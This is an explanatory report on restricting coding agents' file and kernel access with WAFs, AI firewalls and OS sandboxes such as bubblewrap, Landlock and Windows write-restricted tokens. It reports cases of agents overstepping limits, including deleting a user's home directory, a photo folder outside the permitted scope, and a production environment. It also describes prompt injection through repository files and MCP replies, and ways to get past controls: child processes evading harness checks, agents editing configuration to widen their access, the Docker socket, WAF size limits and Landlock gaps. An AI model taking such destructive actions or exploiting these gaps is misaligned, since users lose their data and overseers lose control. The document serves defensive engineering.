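# Restricting an AI agent's file and kernel access with web application firewalls and runtime security layers

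## How an AI agent reaches files and the kernel

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model outputs and feeding back the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on a developer's computer, where they read and edit files, run tests, install software and call services over the network. They have the developer's own permissions unless some control restricts them. Without such a control, an agent that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has manipulated, can also read private keys, alter installed programs or delete data unrelated to its task.

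Web application firewalls and outbound proxies filter an agent's network traffic. Other controls restrict which files it can access or which requests it can make to the operating system, move it into a virtual machine, record its behaviour, or require a person to approve its actions. Each control acts at one place between the model's output and the computer's hardware, and it can stop only what passes through that place.

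### From tool call to system call

The harness is the program around the model. Before each query, it assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of every available tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces the description that Codex sends for its shell tool, which gives the tool's name, a line on what it does, and fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit.

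The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something. In Bolin's example, the request names the shell tool and contains the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that a model can only propose a tool call, so other software has to run the command. OpenAI's hosted service runs it in an isolated container, while on a developer's laptop the harness runs it immediately on the laptop.

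To run `cat`, the harness starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts `cat`. Each is a process, meaning a running program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from other programs' memory. When one process starts another, the new process is the child of the first.

A program such as `cat` has no direct access to the disk. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory, processes and devices. Everything else runs in user space, where the processor refuses any instruction that would take over the hardware. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), describe this separation as a single bit in the processor. When the bit is on, the supervisor program (today's kernel) is running and may change the limits on memory. When it is off, an ordinary program is running, and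 that program can turn it on only while handing control to the supervisor at an entry point fixed in advance. This handover is a system call, a program's request to the kernel.

On Linux, running the command in Bolin's example takes a few system calls: `clone` creates a process, `execve` loads a program into it, `openat` opens the file, and `read` and `write` move its contents. At `openat`, the kernel checks the process's user account against the file's owner and permissions, then returns either a handle to the file or an error. The harness appends the text to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

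A harness inspects the text of a command, which can be a poor guide to what the command does. For example, `make test` may run a compiler, a test runner and scripts from a dozen libraries, each of which starts its own processes and makes system calls. According to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, the harness can't see or control what happens once a subprocess takes over. The red team adds that attackers commonly exploit this gap by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. Limits that the operating system applies also cover these subprocesses, however they were started.

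Not every action goes through the shell. Built-in file tools run inside the harness itself. MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, run as separate processes, sometimes on other machines. Hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically on set events, also run as separate processes. Limits on an agent's access often cover only one of these routes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run shell commands and their child processes in a sandbox, an environment whose limits the operating system enforces from outside the program running in it. The file tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox. A rule that forbids sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore does not stop the built-in Read tool, which follows separate permission rules. Similarly, according to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies to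 Codex's own shell tool, and MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Why the agent has its user's full authority

The kernel attaches a user account to every process, and a child process inherits its parent's account. When a developer launches a harness from a terminal, the harness runs under the developer's account, and so do the shell, `cat` and any other programs it starts. The kernel has no separate category for agents. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *principal* for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and here the only principal is the developer. A central complaint in Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) is that without a separate identity for the agent, an organisation cannot give it tighter permissions or a separate audit trail. Docker has an interest in making this point because it sells a sandbox for coding agents, but the point is correct.

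Ordinary file permissions protect users from one another and the system from its users, but they were never meant to protect a person's files from programs that person starts. Docker describes an October 2025 bug report from a Linux developer whose Claude Code session had run a recursive delete from the root directory. The kernel applied its permissions correctly, and the logs contained thousands of refusals for system directories such as `/bin` and `/etc`, but every file the developer owned was deleted.

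A harness can add a boundary around the workspace, the directory in which the agent is meant to work. How well the boundary protects other files depends on where the check runs. In Claude Code's manual mode, the file tools need approval to access anything outside the starting folder, but Anthropic describes that boundary as a permission prompt and warns that a shell command, once the user approves it, can still write anywhere the user's account can. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox restricts where shell commands can write, but it is off by default.

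Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, tools as system calls and the harness as the kernel. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what a harness lacks. The processor's privileged mode protects a kernel, whereas a harness is an ordinary process running under the developer's account. In all four agents they tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, which are extensible personal assistants rather than coding tools), the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who subverts one has a good chance of subverting the other.

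### Three sources of harm

Employees can cause harm by directing an agent at files or systems that their employer wants left alone. The agent uses authority the employee already had, but acts faster. Settings that the employee can change will not prevent this, so NVIDIA's red team recommends company-wide prohibitions on critical files that neither a user's allowlist (a list of what is permitted, with everything else refused) nor a manual approval can override.

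It can also begin with the model, through error or through misbehaviour such as exceeding its instructions. Docker describes a user who asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository in December 2025 and lost an entire home directory, because the model had added that directory to the end of a delete command. In another case, a user allowed an agent to remove only temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder holding fifteen years of family photographs. The user had stated the restriction in a conversation, but nothing on the path to the disk enforced it. A third case is disputed. According to Docker, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a production environment to fix a small bug, which took a cost-reporting service offline for thirteen hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and called the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. That explanation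 does little to help Amazon's case, since a role with too much authority is what allows a bad decision to cause an outage.

The remaining source is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. NVIDIA's red team lists malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories, project instruction files and replies from MCP servers as carriers of such instructions. Agents are vulnerable because their prompts combine instructions and data in one text. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles of descending priority, but these roles only weight parts of the text and do not form a barrier between instructions and data. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents put trusted and untrusted material into a single shared context. That context also includes command output, such as the result of `cat README.md`, which may be text written by a stranger.

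The kernel receives the same system call from the same account whether the user wanted a deletion, the model requested it by mistake or an attacker induced it. An advantage of enforcement at or near the kernel is that it doesn't need to determine intent, but it must be strong enough to stop an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that systems without protection often have features that prevent mistakes, and that it would be an error to consider such systems at all secure. A confirmation prompt that catches the accidental deletion of a home directory is useful, but if an attacker can bypass it, it counts only as mistake prevention.

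### Least privilege and the enforcement point

Of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection, least privilege applies most directly to agents. Under this principle, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. Another of the principles, fail-safe defaults, favours allowlists over lists of prohibitions, because a mistake in an allowlist usually causes a refusal that someone notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

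Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because nobody knows the full job beforehand. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agent code, gives the example of installing packages and then running tests. The installation needs to use the network and write new files, but the tests should be allowed to do neither. One set of privileges for both steps is therefore too broad for the tests or too narrow for the installation.

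Least privilege determines how much to allow. What a mechanism needs in order to enforce any such limit is the subject of Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which a panel of specialists prepared for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel's worry was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. That is a fair description of a hijacked coding agent. The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, the idea that the system validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of access. An enforcement point, the place where software checks a request and allows or refuses it, must then satisfy three demands:

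- it must be tamper-proof;
- the system must always invoke it;
- it must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

Anderson applied the demands to a commercial Honeywell computer of the time, which ran the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system was acting on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The whole operating system could not serve as the enforcement point either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to verify. Penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

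A check inside an agent's harness does badly on the same test. Child processes and tools that take another route bypass it, and it isn't tamper-proof if the agent can edit the harness's configuration. NVIDIA's red team therefore wants those files closed to the agent even inside the workspace, with no option for the user to approve a change. Anthropic similarly warns that if Claude Code's file isolation is switched off, a command could write to startup files or settings and so widen its own access on the next run. A check in the kernel does much better on both counts, because user-space programs cannot open a file without a system call and cannot rewrite the kernel's rules. But it fails on size, because Linux is vastly larger than the system that Anderson's panel judged unverifiable.

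A system's *trusted computing base* (TCB) is everything that has to work for its protection to hold. NIST's glossary defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means that the protection fails if the component does, not that the component is reliable. Wang and Zheng list the host kernel, Sandlock's supervisor process and the agent runtime as Sandlock's TCB, and treat flaws in the kernel itself as out of scope. Sandlock has only about 7,000 lines of its own code, but its safety depends on a much larger kernel.

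Anderson's rule was that if a system suspends its security check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same demands. Claude Code lets users list commands that run outside its sandbox because they do not work inside it. Each listed command adds a program, with all its features, to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

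### Eight test actions

One example is enough to compare the controls. A developer has an agent maintain a code repository, the workspace, on a laptop. The developer's home directory holds the repository, an editor, some locally installed tools and a private SSH key, a file that proves the developer's identity to other servers. The developer has also supplied a credential for a production database. The table shows what happens when the agent attempts each of eight actions with the developer's authority and no other control in place.

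| Action | What reaches the kernel | Result with no added control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a source file | A request to open a file in the workspace | Succeeds |
| 2. Read the private SSH key in the home directory | A request to open a file outside the workspace | Succeeds, since the developer owns the key |
| 3. Edit a source file | A request to write in the workspace | Succeeds |
| 4. Change a locally installed development tool that the editor later runs | A request to write elsewhere in the home directory | Succeeds |
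| 5. Install a package from a public registry | Connections, many file writes, often new processes | Succeeds |
| 6. Send data to an allowed domain | A connection and outgoing bytes | Succeeds |
| 7. Ask for a privileged kernel operation, such as loading a module | A system call reserved for the administrator | Fails, unless the agent can obtain administrator rights |
| 8. Delete rows in the production database with the supplied credential | A connection and outgoing bytes | Succeeds if the credential permits deletion |

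Reading and editing source files (actions 1 and 3) are the agent's job, so a control that blocks them is useless. The case for blocking access to the SSH key is clearer, though NVIDIA's red team allows an exception when a task needs a particular key. Reading the key does limited damage until its contents leave the machine, which links it to action 6. Anthropic therefore argues that file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent with open network access can send keys out, and an agent with open file access can escape the sandbox and gain network access.

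If an agent alters a development tool, the harm comes later, when the tool runs. NVIDIA's red team mentions an altered copy of `python` or `node` in the user's local program directory. When the editor starts that copy, it runs with the developer's permissions, outside any limits that applied to the agent. Installing a package can let third-party code run in a similar way, often immediately, through installation scripts.

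Sending data to an allowed domain is on the list because approving a destination does not control what is sent there. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent with legitimate access to a model provider's address can reach an attacker's endpoint through that same address. Loading a kernel module is the only action on the list that ordinary permissions already block. It is also the one that would undo the protections against the others, since a module runs inside the kernel and can switch off any check there.

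Deleting database rows differs from the other seven because the database server decides whether to allow it. The kernel handles only a connection and, usually, encrypted bytes. The server bases its decision on the credential, so once the agent holds that credential, file permissions on the laptop don't affect the outcome.

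## Web application firewalls and what they can see

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects a web application's incoming HTTP requests and outgoing responses and blocks those that match its rules. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and other programs use to communicate with web servers. Trustwave's *ModSecurity Reference Manual*, which covers an open-source WAF, describes WAFs as an external security layer that detects or prevents attacks before they reach a web application. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, describes its WAF as a way to monitor HTTP requests that arrive at a customer's protected web resources.

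These definitions fit a threat that comes from outside in a request, but much of a coding agent's work on a laptop involves no web request. Vendors nevertheless marketed several WAF products in 2026 as protection for agents or against them, so it is useful to know exactly what a WAF receives.

### One request through a WAF

In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into, for example, the search box on a shop's website, hoping that the application will paste the text into its own database query and run it. The attack is named after SQL, the language programs use to query most databases.

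The shop's operator routes the request through the WAF before it reaches the application. The WAF may be a module in the web server, a separate machine or a cloud provider's service. The browser encrypted the request, so it must be decrypted before the WAF can apply rules to its contents. To allow this, the operator gives the site's private key to the WAF or to a load balancer in front of it.

The WAF then parses the request into the address, cookies, body, and headers (short labelled fields, such as the length of the body) and applies its rules to these parts. For example, one rule in the OWASP CRS, a free rule set, matches if the length header contains anything except digits. Other rules match pieces of database syntax in fields that a user can fill in, and would catch the text in the search box.

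A WAF inspects a request only up to a size limit. According to AWS, its WAF inspects the first 8 KB of the request body for some services and the first 16 KB for others, where customers can raise the limit to 64 KB. If the WAF allows the request, the application receives all of it, including the part the WAF did not inspect. Operators can prevent this with a rule, placed ahead of the others, that blocks any request over the limit. Operators of agent services have more reason than most to add this rule, because requests to a language model can contain whole files and long conversations.

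After matching, the WAF forwards the request, blocks it or only logs it. The application's response also passes through the WAF. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes how the WAF first runs the rules for the request's headers and body, then makes a decision on the request, and repeats both steps for the response. Blocking a response only withholds it, because the application has already carried out the request.

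### Blocklists, allowlists and anomaly scores

A WAF's rules can form an allowlist or its opposite, a blocklist, which refuses what it describes and lets everything else through. The shop could write an allowlist rule that accepts only eight digits in its order-number field, but only someone who knows the shop's application can write that rule. Blocklist rules work in front of any application, so general-purpose rule sets consist mostly of them. *CRS Documentation* describes OWASP CRS, a rule set from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, as generic attack detection for ModSecurity and compatible WAFs. A blocklist lets through any attack that its rules don't describe.

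A match on a minor rule is weak evidence of an attack. An apostrophe in a search box may be the start of an SQL injection or part of the name O'Brien. The CRS therefore separates detection from blocking. Each rule that matches adds points to an *anomaly score*, and the WAF compares the total with a threshold once all the request rules have run. A critical match adds 5, an error 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2, and these values are the same in version 4 of the rule set. If the matching rules add s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and the threshold is T, the WAF blocks the request when

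s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ T

A request that matches one critical rule and one warning rule scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the WAF blocks it at the project's default threshold of 5 but not at a threshold of 10. At the default, one critical match or two warnings are enough to block a request, but one warning is not. Responses are scored separately, with a default threshold of 4, which according to the project is low enough for any single response rule to block.

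Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it weakens detection of some attacks more than others. More than 50 CRS rules cover SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack easily scores 15 or 20. A rare protocol attack may match only one rule and score 5, so any threshold above 5 lets it through. The CRS project therefore advises raising the threshold only temporarily, while an operator tunes out false alarms.

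Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites, offers thresholds of 25, 40 (the default) and 60 in its version of the Core Rule Set (CRS). If a critical match still adds 5, a request needs eight of them to reach 40, and an SQL injection that scores 20 would pass even at 25. The CRS project calls this an improper implementation that will let attacks bypass the rules. According to Cloudflare's documentation, file uploads may trigger a block at 25, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. The project still has the stronger argument about this rule set, because no rule can block a request by itself at a threshold of 25 or more. However, Cloudflare's customers can add their own rules, so the threshold alone doesn't determine how much the whole product blocks.

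False alarms occur even at the recommended settings. OWASP CRS warns that its rules sometimes block a legitimate request because it contains a suspicious sequence of characters. Operators choose among four "paranoia levels", each of which switches on more rules than the last. They deal with false alarms by writing exclusions, which disable a rule for a particular field or address, and OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* says this can be a substantial amount of work. A fresh installation can produce thousands of false alarms at the higher levels, according to netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*.

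Agents probably make this worse. *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tool calls over the web, uses as an example a tool named `execute_sql`, whose argument is a database query. Rules that detect database commands would match every normal use of this tool. An operator would have to exclude the argument from those rules, which would remove protection from the field where an attacker would put a harmful query.

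### What a WAF is not

People confuse WAFs with other controls, including network firewalls and AI firewalls. Network firewalls are the oldest of these controls. AI firewalls inspect prompts, model outputs or tool traffic for injected instructions or sensitive data.

| Control | What it inspects | Where it runs | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewall | Addresses, ports and connection types | On a network or a computer | A connection to a forbidden server |
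| WAF | Decrypted HTTP requests and responses | In front of a web application | A request that resembles a known attack |
| AI firewall | The text of prompts, outputs or tool traffic | Usually in front of an application that uses a model | A prompt that a detector scores as an injection |
| Protection built into the application | Values inside the program, with the user's identity and earlier results | In the application's own code | A tool result, before it enters the prompt |

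Protection inside the application has access to the most information. Arcjet (2026), a security company, introduced a product of this kind called Guards in April 2026. Developers add its rules at the points in their code where untrusted input arrives, and a rule can then check a tool call's result for prompt injection before the model receives it. Arcjet argues that most of an agent's execution never touches an HTTP boundary. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but it holds for shell commands, which run without a web server. However, the rules protect only the code paths where developers remembered to add them.

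### AI firewalls

Ordinary WAF rules suit applications with a fixed set of operations. As Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains, a language model accepts any sentence, so there is no fixed list of operations to permit or deny. Cloudflare's product first finds which addresses on a customer's site lead to a language model, then extracts the prompt from each request and runs it through detectors for prompt injection, personal data and unsafe or unwanted topics. The results become extra fields on the request, which the customer's WAF rules can combine with other evidence. A rule could block a probable injection only if it comes from an IP address that has been probing the login page.

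Extracting the prompt is a weak point because each application can put it in a different place. If Cloudflare's software does not recognise the format, it scans the entire request body, which the company says can cause false alarms, for example when a customer's name in another field triggers the detector for personal data. According to the product's documentation, *AI Security for Apps*, detection covers only JSON requests. An operator can close that gap with an ordinary rule that blocks other formats at the same address.

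Fastly, a competitor, launched its own AI Firewall in September 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Fastly launches AI firewall & runtime control tools* that it evaluates prompts in the request path before they reach the model. A separate feature enforces *API contracts*, which specify the operations a web service supports and the format of its requests. Fastly argues that agents may call unsupported operations or send malformed requests, and a contract can stop both because it works as an allowlist. A contract cannot stop an agent from making a well-formed request for a supported operation that it should not perform.

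All of this comes from the makers themselves, and neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the result of an independent test. Anyone can read the public rules behind the CRS's anomaly scores and try them against their own traffic, but an operator who sets a threshold for a prompt-injection score has no similar way to find out why a prompt scored high.

Injected instructions often reach a coding agent in a repository file, which the harness opens locally, so an AI firewall in front of a web application never receives them. The text leaves the laptop with the next query to the model. An outbound proxy could inspect it at that point, but only after the harness has read the file.

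### Rules that recognise tool calls

MCP gives a WAF something more definite to inspect than a prompt. When an agent calls a tool on a remote MCP server, its client sends an HTTP request whose body names the tool and contains the arguments. Before a July 2026 revision of the protocol, a filter had to parse the body to identify the tool. The client must now also copy the method and the tool's name into two headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. Each request also now carries its own protocol version and client details (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a filter can evaluate it without a record of the session.

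Copying the tool name into a header is risky because the header might name a harmless tool while the body calls a dangerous one. The specification requires any server that processes the body to reject a request if the two names differ. A WAF that reads only the headers therefore depends on the server behind it to compare them, which makes the server part of the WAF's trusted computing base.

MCP traffic can be hard to recognise. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, point out that an MCP server can sit at any web address, so a search for "mcp" in the address misses some servers and occasionally matches an unrelated service. The protocol's version header is a better sign. They conclude that its presence is strong evidence of MCP but that its absence doesn't rule MCP out, because older clients omit it from their first request and nonconforming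 ones may never send it.

Several vendors sell rules built on these signals:

- Salt Security (2026) released a rule set for the AWS WAF in August. The company says it labels MCP traffic, blocks access without authentication and limits the rate of suspicious requests.
- Radware's product, as reported in Help Net Security's *Radware MCP Server Protection monitors agent activity and guards against protocol abuse*, protects the MCP server itself. The company claims protection against protocol abuse, attempts to list a server's tools and floods of tool calls.

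Neither announcement includes measurements, so both lists describe intended functions.

*MCP Mitigation Controls*, documentation from another security company, Wallarm, explains the mechanism in more detail. An access policy can allow only administrators to call a tool named `delete_account`. A second control gets each tool's expected arguments from the server's own list of tools, then checks that a call names a listed tool and that its arguments have the right types, with no unexpected arguments. By default, it still permits calls to tools missing from the list, so operators who want to allow only listed tools must change that setting. For 15 minutes after the list changes, the control logs violations without blocking them, to avoid false alarms.

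Checking argument types does little to restrict file access. If a tool reads whatever file its `path` argument names, calls to read a private SSH key and a source file both fit the schema, because both paths are text. To restrict the tool, someone has to write a rule about the argument's value.

### Why a WAF cannot restrict local files or the kernel

With the mechanism in view, the central argument is short:

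1. A WAF can allow or refuse only HTTP traffic that somebody has routed through it.
2. An agent that opens a local file or makes a system call does not send an HTTP message to do so.
3. Therefore a WAF can neither allow nor refuse a local file read or a system call.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises. The claim about routing is close to a matter of definition. The claim about system calls needs some care, because a program also makes system calls when it sends a web request. A WAF on the route can block that request, but only after the kernel has accepted the calls that sent it.

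A WAF can prevent some file access by blocking the request that would cause it. The CRS, for example, contains rules against *local file inclusion*, an attack in which a request tricks a web application into opening a file on its own server. The WAF can recognize such a request because the file's name appears in the request's text. It has no effect on a program, such as a coding agent's shell, that opens the same file for any other reason.

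Products that connect a WAF to a sensor in the kernel are a better candidate. Kodem's *Agentic AI Security* describes a sensor that notices when a software package scans the directories that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials. Kodem's system can then write a rule and send it to the WAF, which may well block the attacker's next web request, but the package has already accessed the directory. The sensor's side would have to restrict file access, through monitoring and blocking in the kernel.

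Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent and communicate with it through standard input and output, a direct channel between two processes. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, who work on Cloudflare's network filters, state that proxies cannot see tool calls sent this way. A WAF can therefore see a call to a remote server but miss a call to a local server that uses the same protocol, tool name and arguments.

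There are three real exceptions to the conclusion's practical force, though none to its logic.

When people use an agent running on a server through a web page, a WAF or AI firewall can refuse a user's prompt and inspect the agent's answer for secrets. It cannot see or block what the agent does on the server in between. However many tool calls a prompt leads to, the firewall receives one request and one response.

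File or command tools may also be available over HTTP, in which case file access begins as a web request that a WAF can block. AWS offers this for AgentCore Gateway, its service for connecting agents to tools. According to AWS, the WAF evaluates every inbound request, and a blocked call to an MCP tool returns an error to the client without reaching the tool. If the WAF is unreachable, the gateway refuses the request by default, though a customer can choose to let such requests through unchecked. The WAF protects only the gateway, so an agent with a shell on the machine that holds the files can read them without the tool.

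Finally, the agent may call a web service that has its own WAF. The service's operator controls the rules, and the WAF protects the service from the agent as it would from any other client. It does not protect the developer's laptop.

### Three of the test actions

If the agent in the running example reads the private SSH key (action 2), the harness or a shell command opens the file on the laptop, so a WAF receives no traffic and cannot block the read. A WAF could refuse the read only if the agent had no direct access to the developer's files and had to request them through a tool served over HTTP. The rule should then allow paths inside the workspace and refuse all others. The server would also need to resolve each path to the actual file, because different paths can lead to the same file.

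Loading a kernel module (action 7) is a system call, which does not pass through a WAF, so ordinary permissions remain the only barrier. Serving the command tool over HTTP helps little, because although the WAF would receive the text of the command and could block the usual one for loading modules, it would, like a harness, miss a script started by a permitted command such as `make test`. Enforcing the limit in the kernel, where the system call arrives, would fix this.

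Of the three actions, only deleting rows in the production database (action 8) might plausibly pass through a WAF, depending on the route. Most database programs connect through the database's own protocol, which a WAF does not parse. If the database sits behind a web service or an MCP tool such as `execute_sql`, the WAF does receive the request, but its attack rules have little to match because the credential is valid and the deletion is a normal use of the service.

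A rule that reserves deletion for certain roles would work better, but the agent has the role of whatever credential the developer gave it. It is more useful to issue the agent a credential without the right to delete, a limit the database itself can enforce. On its internal MCP servers, Cloudflare also uses software called WriteGuard, which assigns each tool a risk tier and can block a critical action before the tool runs. Blocking the action beforehand matters more for deletions than for data leaks, because a WAF that blocks the response to a deletion cannot restore the rows.

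## File rules: what an agent may read and write

File rules determine which files a process may open and what it may do with them. For example, an agent that tries to open a private SSH key makes a system call, which the kernel can refuse, but sends no web request for a web application firewall to inspect. The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code depend on such rules.

### The goal as set inclusion

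Let W be the set of files in the workspace, and let R be a set of files elsewhere that the agent may read but not change, such as compilers and system libraries. For a process p that the harness starts, file rules should guarantee that

written(p) ⊆ W

read(p) ⊆ W ∪ R

Here written(p) contains every file that p or any of its descendants writes, and read(p) contains every file that they read. Writing includes creating, renaming, emptying and deleting. An agent that deletes a home directory therefore breaks the condition on writes, and one that reads the SSH key breaks the condition on reads unless the key is in R.

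The conditions apply to a file regardless of the path used to reach it. A symbolic link (a file that points to another path) in the workspace can lead to the SSH key. A harness that compares only the text of paths would treat the link as inside W. The kernel follows the link before it checks permissions, so its rules apply to the key itself.

The conditions also cover only the agent's shell and its descendants. Docker's background service, for example, is not a descendant of the shell, but it starts containers for any program that can reach its socket, the channel through which local programs send it requests. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a setting that opens this socket to sandboxed commands effectively gives them access to the whole host. Such a command could satisfy both conditions while Docker wrote outside W on its behalf. The fix is to block sockets that lead to services outside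 the sandbox.

### Ways to enforce the boundary

Operating systems offer several mechanisms, and most of them predate coding agents.

| Mechanism | How it limits files | Main difficulty with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Ordinary permissions apply to a second account | The account needs access to the developer's project and tools |
| Mount namespace (Linux) | The process gets its own view of the file tree | Some systems and containers disable the kernel features it needs |
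| Landlock (Linux) | The process gives up rights and cannot regain them | A rule cannot make an exception inside a directory that another rule opens |
| AppArmor, SELinux (Linux) | An administrator sets a policy for the system | Each new project may need a policy change |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | The system applies a profile to a command | It works only on macOS |
| Write-restricted token (Windows) | Windows makes a second check on each write | It leaves reads as they were |

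The simplest approach is to run the agent under its own user account. The kernel's existing permission checks then stop it from reading the developer's SSH key, because normally only the key's owner can read it. However, the workspace also belongs to the developer, so someone has to give the agent's account access to it and to any tools the developer installed privately.

Codex on Windows needs many of those grants. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI runs sandboxed commands under separate accounts that Codex creates. By default, Windows users cannot read each other's profile directories, so even simple reads often failed. The setup program now lets the sandbox accounts read the developer's profile directory, the program directories and others. This access removes much of the confidentiality that separate accounts could have provided.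 OpenAI chose separate accounts for network control, because Windows Firewall can block one account's traffic but cannot single out a restricted process running as the developer.

On Linux, a mount namespace gives a process its own view of the file tree. A launcher builds this view from parts of the real tree, for example by mounting system directories read-only and the workspace writable. If the launcher leaves out the directory that holds the SSH key, no path in the process's view leads to the key. Codex and Claude Code use bubblewrap, a small program that builds such views without administrator rights.

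Bubblewrap depends on the kernel letting ordinary users create namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent this through AppArmor by default, so Anthropic supplies a profile that lifts the restriction for bubblewrap alone. Bubblewrap may not work inside a Docker container, in which case OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends configuring the container itself to provide the isolation. Claude Code has a weaker mode for containers, but Anthropic says it considerably reduces security and should be used only where something else enforces isolation.

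AppArmor and SELinux are *mandatory* access controls: an administrator writes the policy, and ordinary users cannot loosen it. AppArmor policies list the paths a program may use, while SELinux labels processes and files and specifies which labels may interact. Both suit a server program whose files an administrator knows in advance, but they are less convenient for a developer who starts an agent in a new repository every week.

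On macOS, Codex runs commands through a system program that applies a Seatbelt profile. Wiesen notes that Codex can generate a new profile whenever the policy changes, whereas his Windows design has to change permissions on the developer's real files, which can be slow.

Windows had no ready equivalent. Wiesen's team rejected AppContainer, Windows' built-in application sandbox, because it suits programs that know in advance exactly what they need. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the developer's actual project, and Windows Home does not include it. The team also considered marking the workspace as "low integrity", a label that lets less trusted processes write there, but that would have opened it to every low-integrity process on the computer.

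They settled on a *write-restricted token*. A token records a process's identity and privileges, and this kind makes Windows check each write twice. If S is the token's list of additional identities, Windows permits a write to file f only when

user may write f, and some s in S may write f

The list contains an identity created only for the sandbox, and Codex gives it write access to the workspace and any other directories the user has configured. The developer's own permissions are no longer enough to allow writes elsewhere. Reads skip the additional check, which suits a policy that doesn't restrict them.

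### A Landlock rule set, step by step

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains the sequence with a program that may read and run files in `/usr` but write nothing:

1. The program asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports. Versions differ in what they can control. The original one, in Linux 5.13, could not stop a process from truncating (shortening or emptying) a file, and the third version can.
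2. It creates a rule set and declares the rights that the set *handles*, such as reading a file, listing a directory, writing, creating and deleting. Landlock will refuse any handled right that no rule grants. It generally ignores undeclared rights, so that a kernel update does not break existing programs.
3. It opens the directory `/usr` and adds a rule that grants reading, listing and execution there. The grant covers everything beneath `/usr`.
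4. It gives up the ability to gain privileges, for example by starting a program that runs with administrator rights.
5. It applies the rule set to itself. From then on it can add restrictions but not remove any, and every process it starts inherits them.

A harness can carry out these steps in a new process just before that process loads the requested command. The command is then restricted from the start, while the harness keeps its own access. Using a new process also avoids leaving some of the harness's threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel, unrestricted. By default, the rule set restricts only the thread that applies it and that thread's descendants. Landlock's eighth version added an option to restrict all of a process's threads.

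A process can apply several rule sets, up to a limit of 16. Suppose that rule set i handles the rights Hᵢ, and that Gᵢ(f) contains all rights that its rules grant on file f or on any directory above f. Landlock allows a request for the rights Q on f when, for every rule set i,

Q ∩ Hᵢ ⊆ Gᵢ(f)

The file's ordinary permissions and any AppArmor or SELinux policy must also allow the request. Every rule set must allow it too, so adding a rule set can only narrow access. Within a single rule set, rights from all the matching rules add up, so a rule on a subdirectory cannot take away what a rule on its parent grants.

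An agent's rights to a file depend on where the file is, so moving a file from a read-only directory into its workspace would let the agent change it. Landlock therefore blocks moves between directories unless the rules explicitly allow them in both, and it blocks any move that would give the process more rights over the file.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, the restrictions do not apply to files that a process opened before it applied the rules. A harness should therefore close any open files that a command does not need before starting it. Landlock also cannot currently control the system calls that change a file's permissions or owner, or those that report its size and dates. A sandboxed process could therefore change the permissions of the developer's files outside the workspace, even without being able to read their contents. A read-only mount prevents that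 change, which is one reason to use bubblewrap as well.

Old kernels are another gap. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program uses whatever restrictions the running kernel supports. This makes sense for limiting the damage from an application's own bugs, but it is less satisfactory for sandboxing code that may be hostile, because the user may not know that part of the boundary is missing. Sandlock, the Linux sandbox for agent code, will not run on kernels that lack Landlock version 6 or later.

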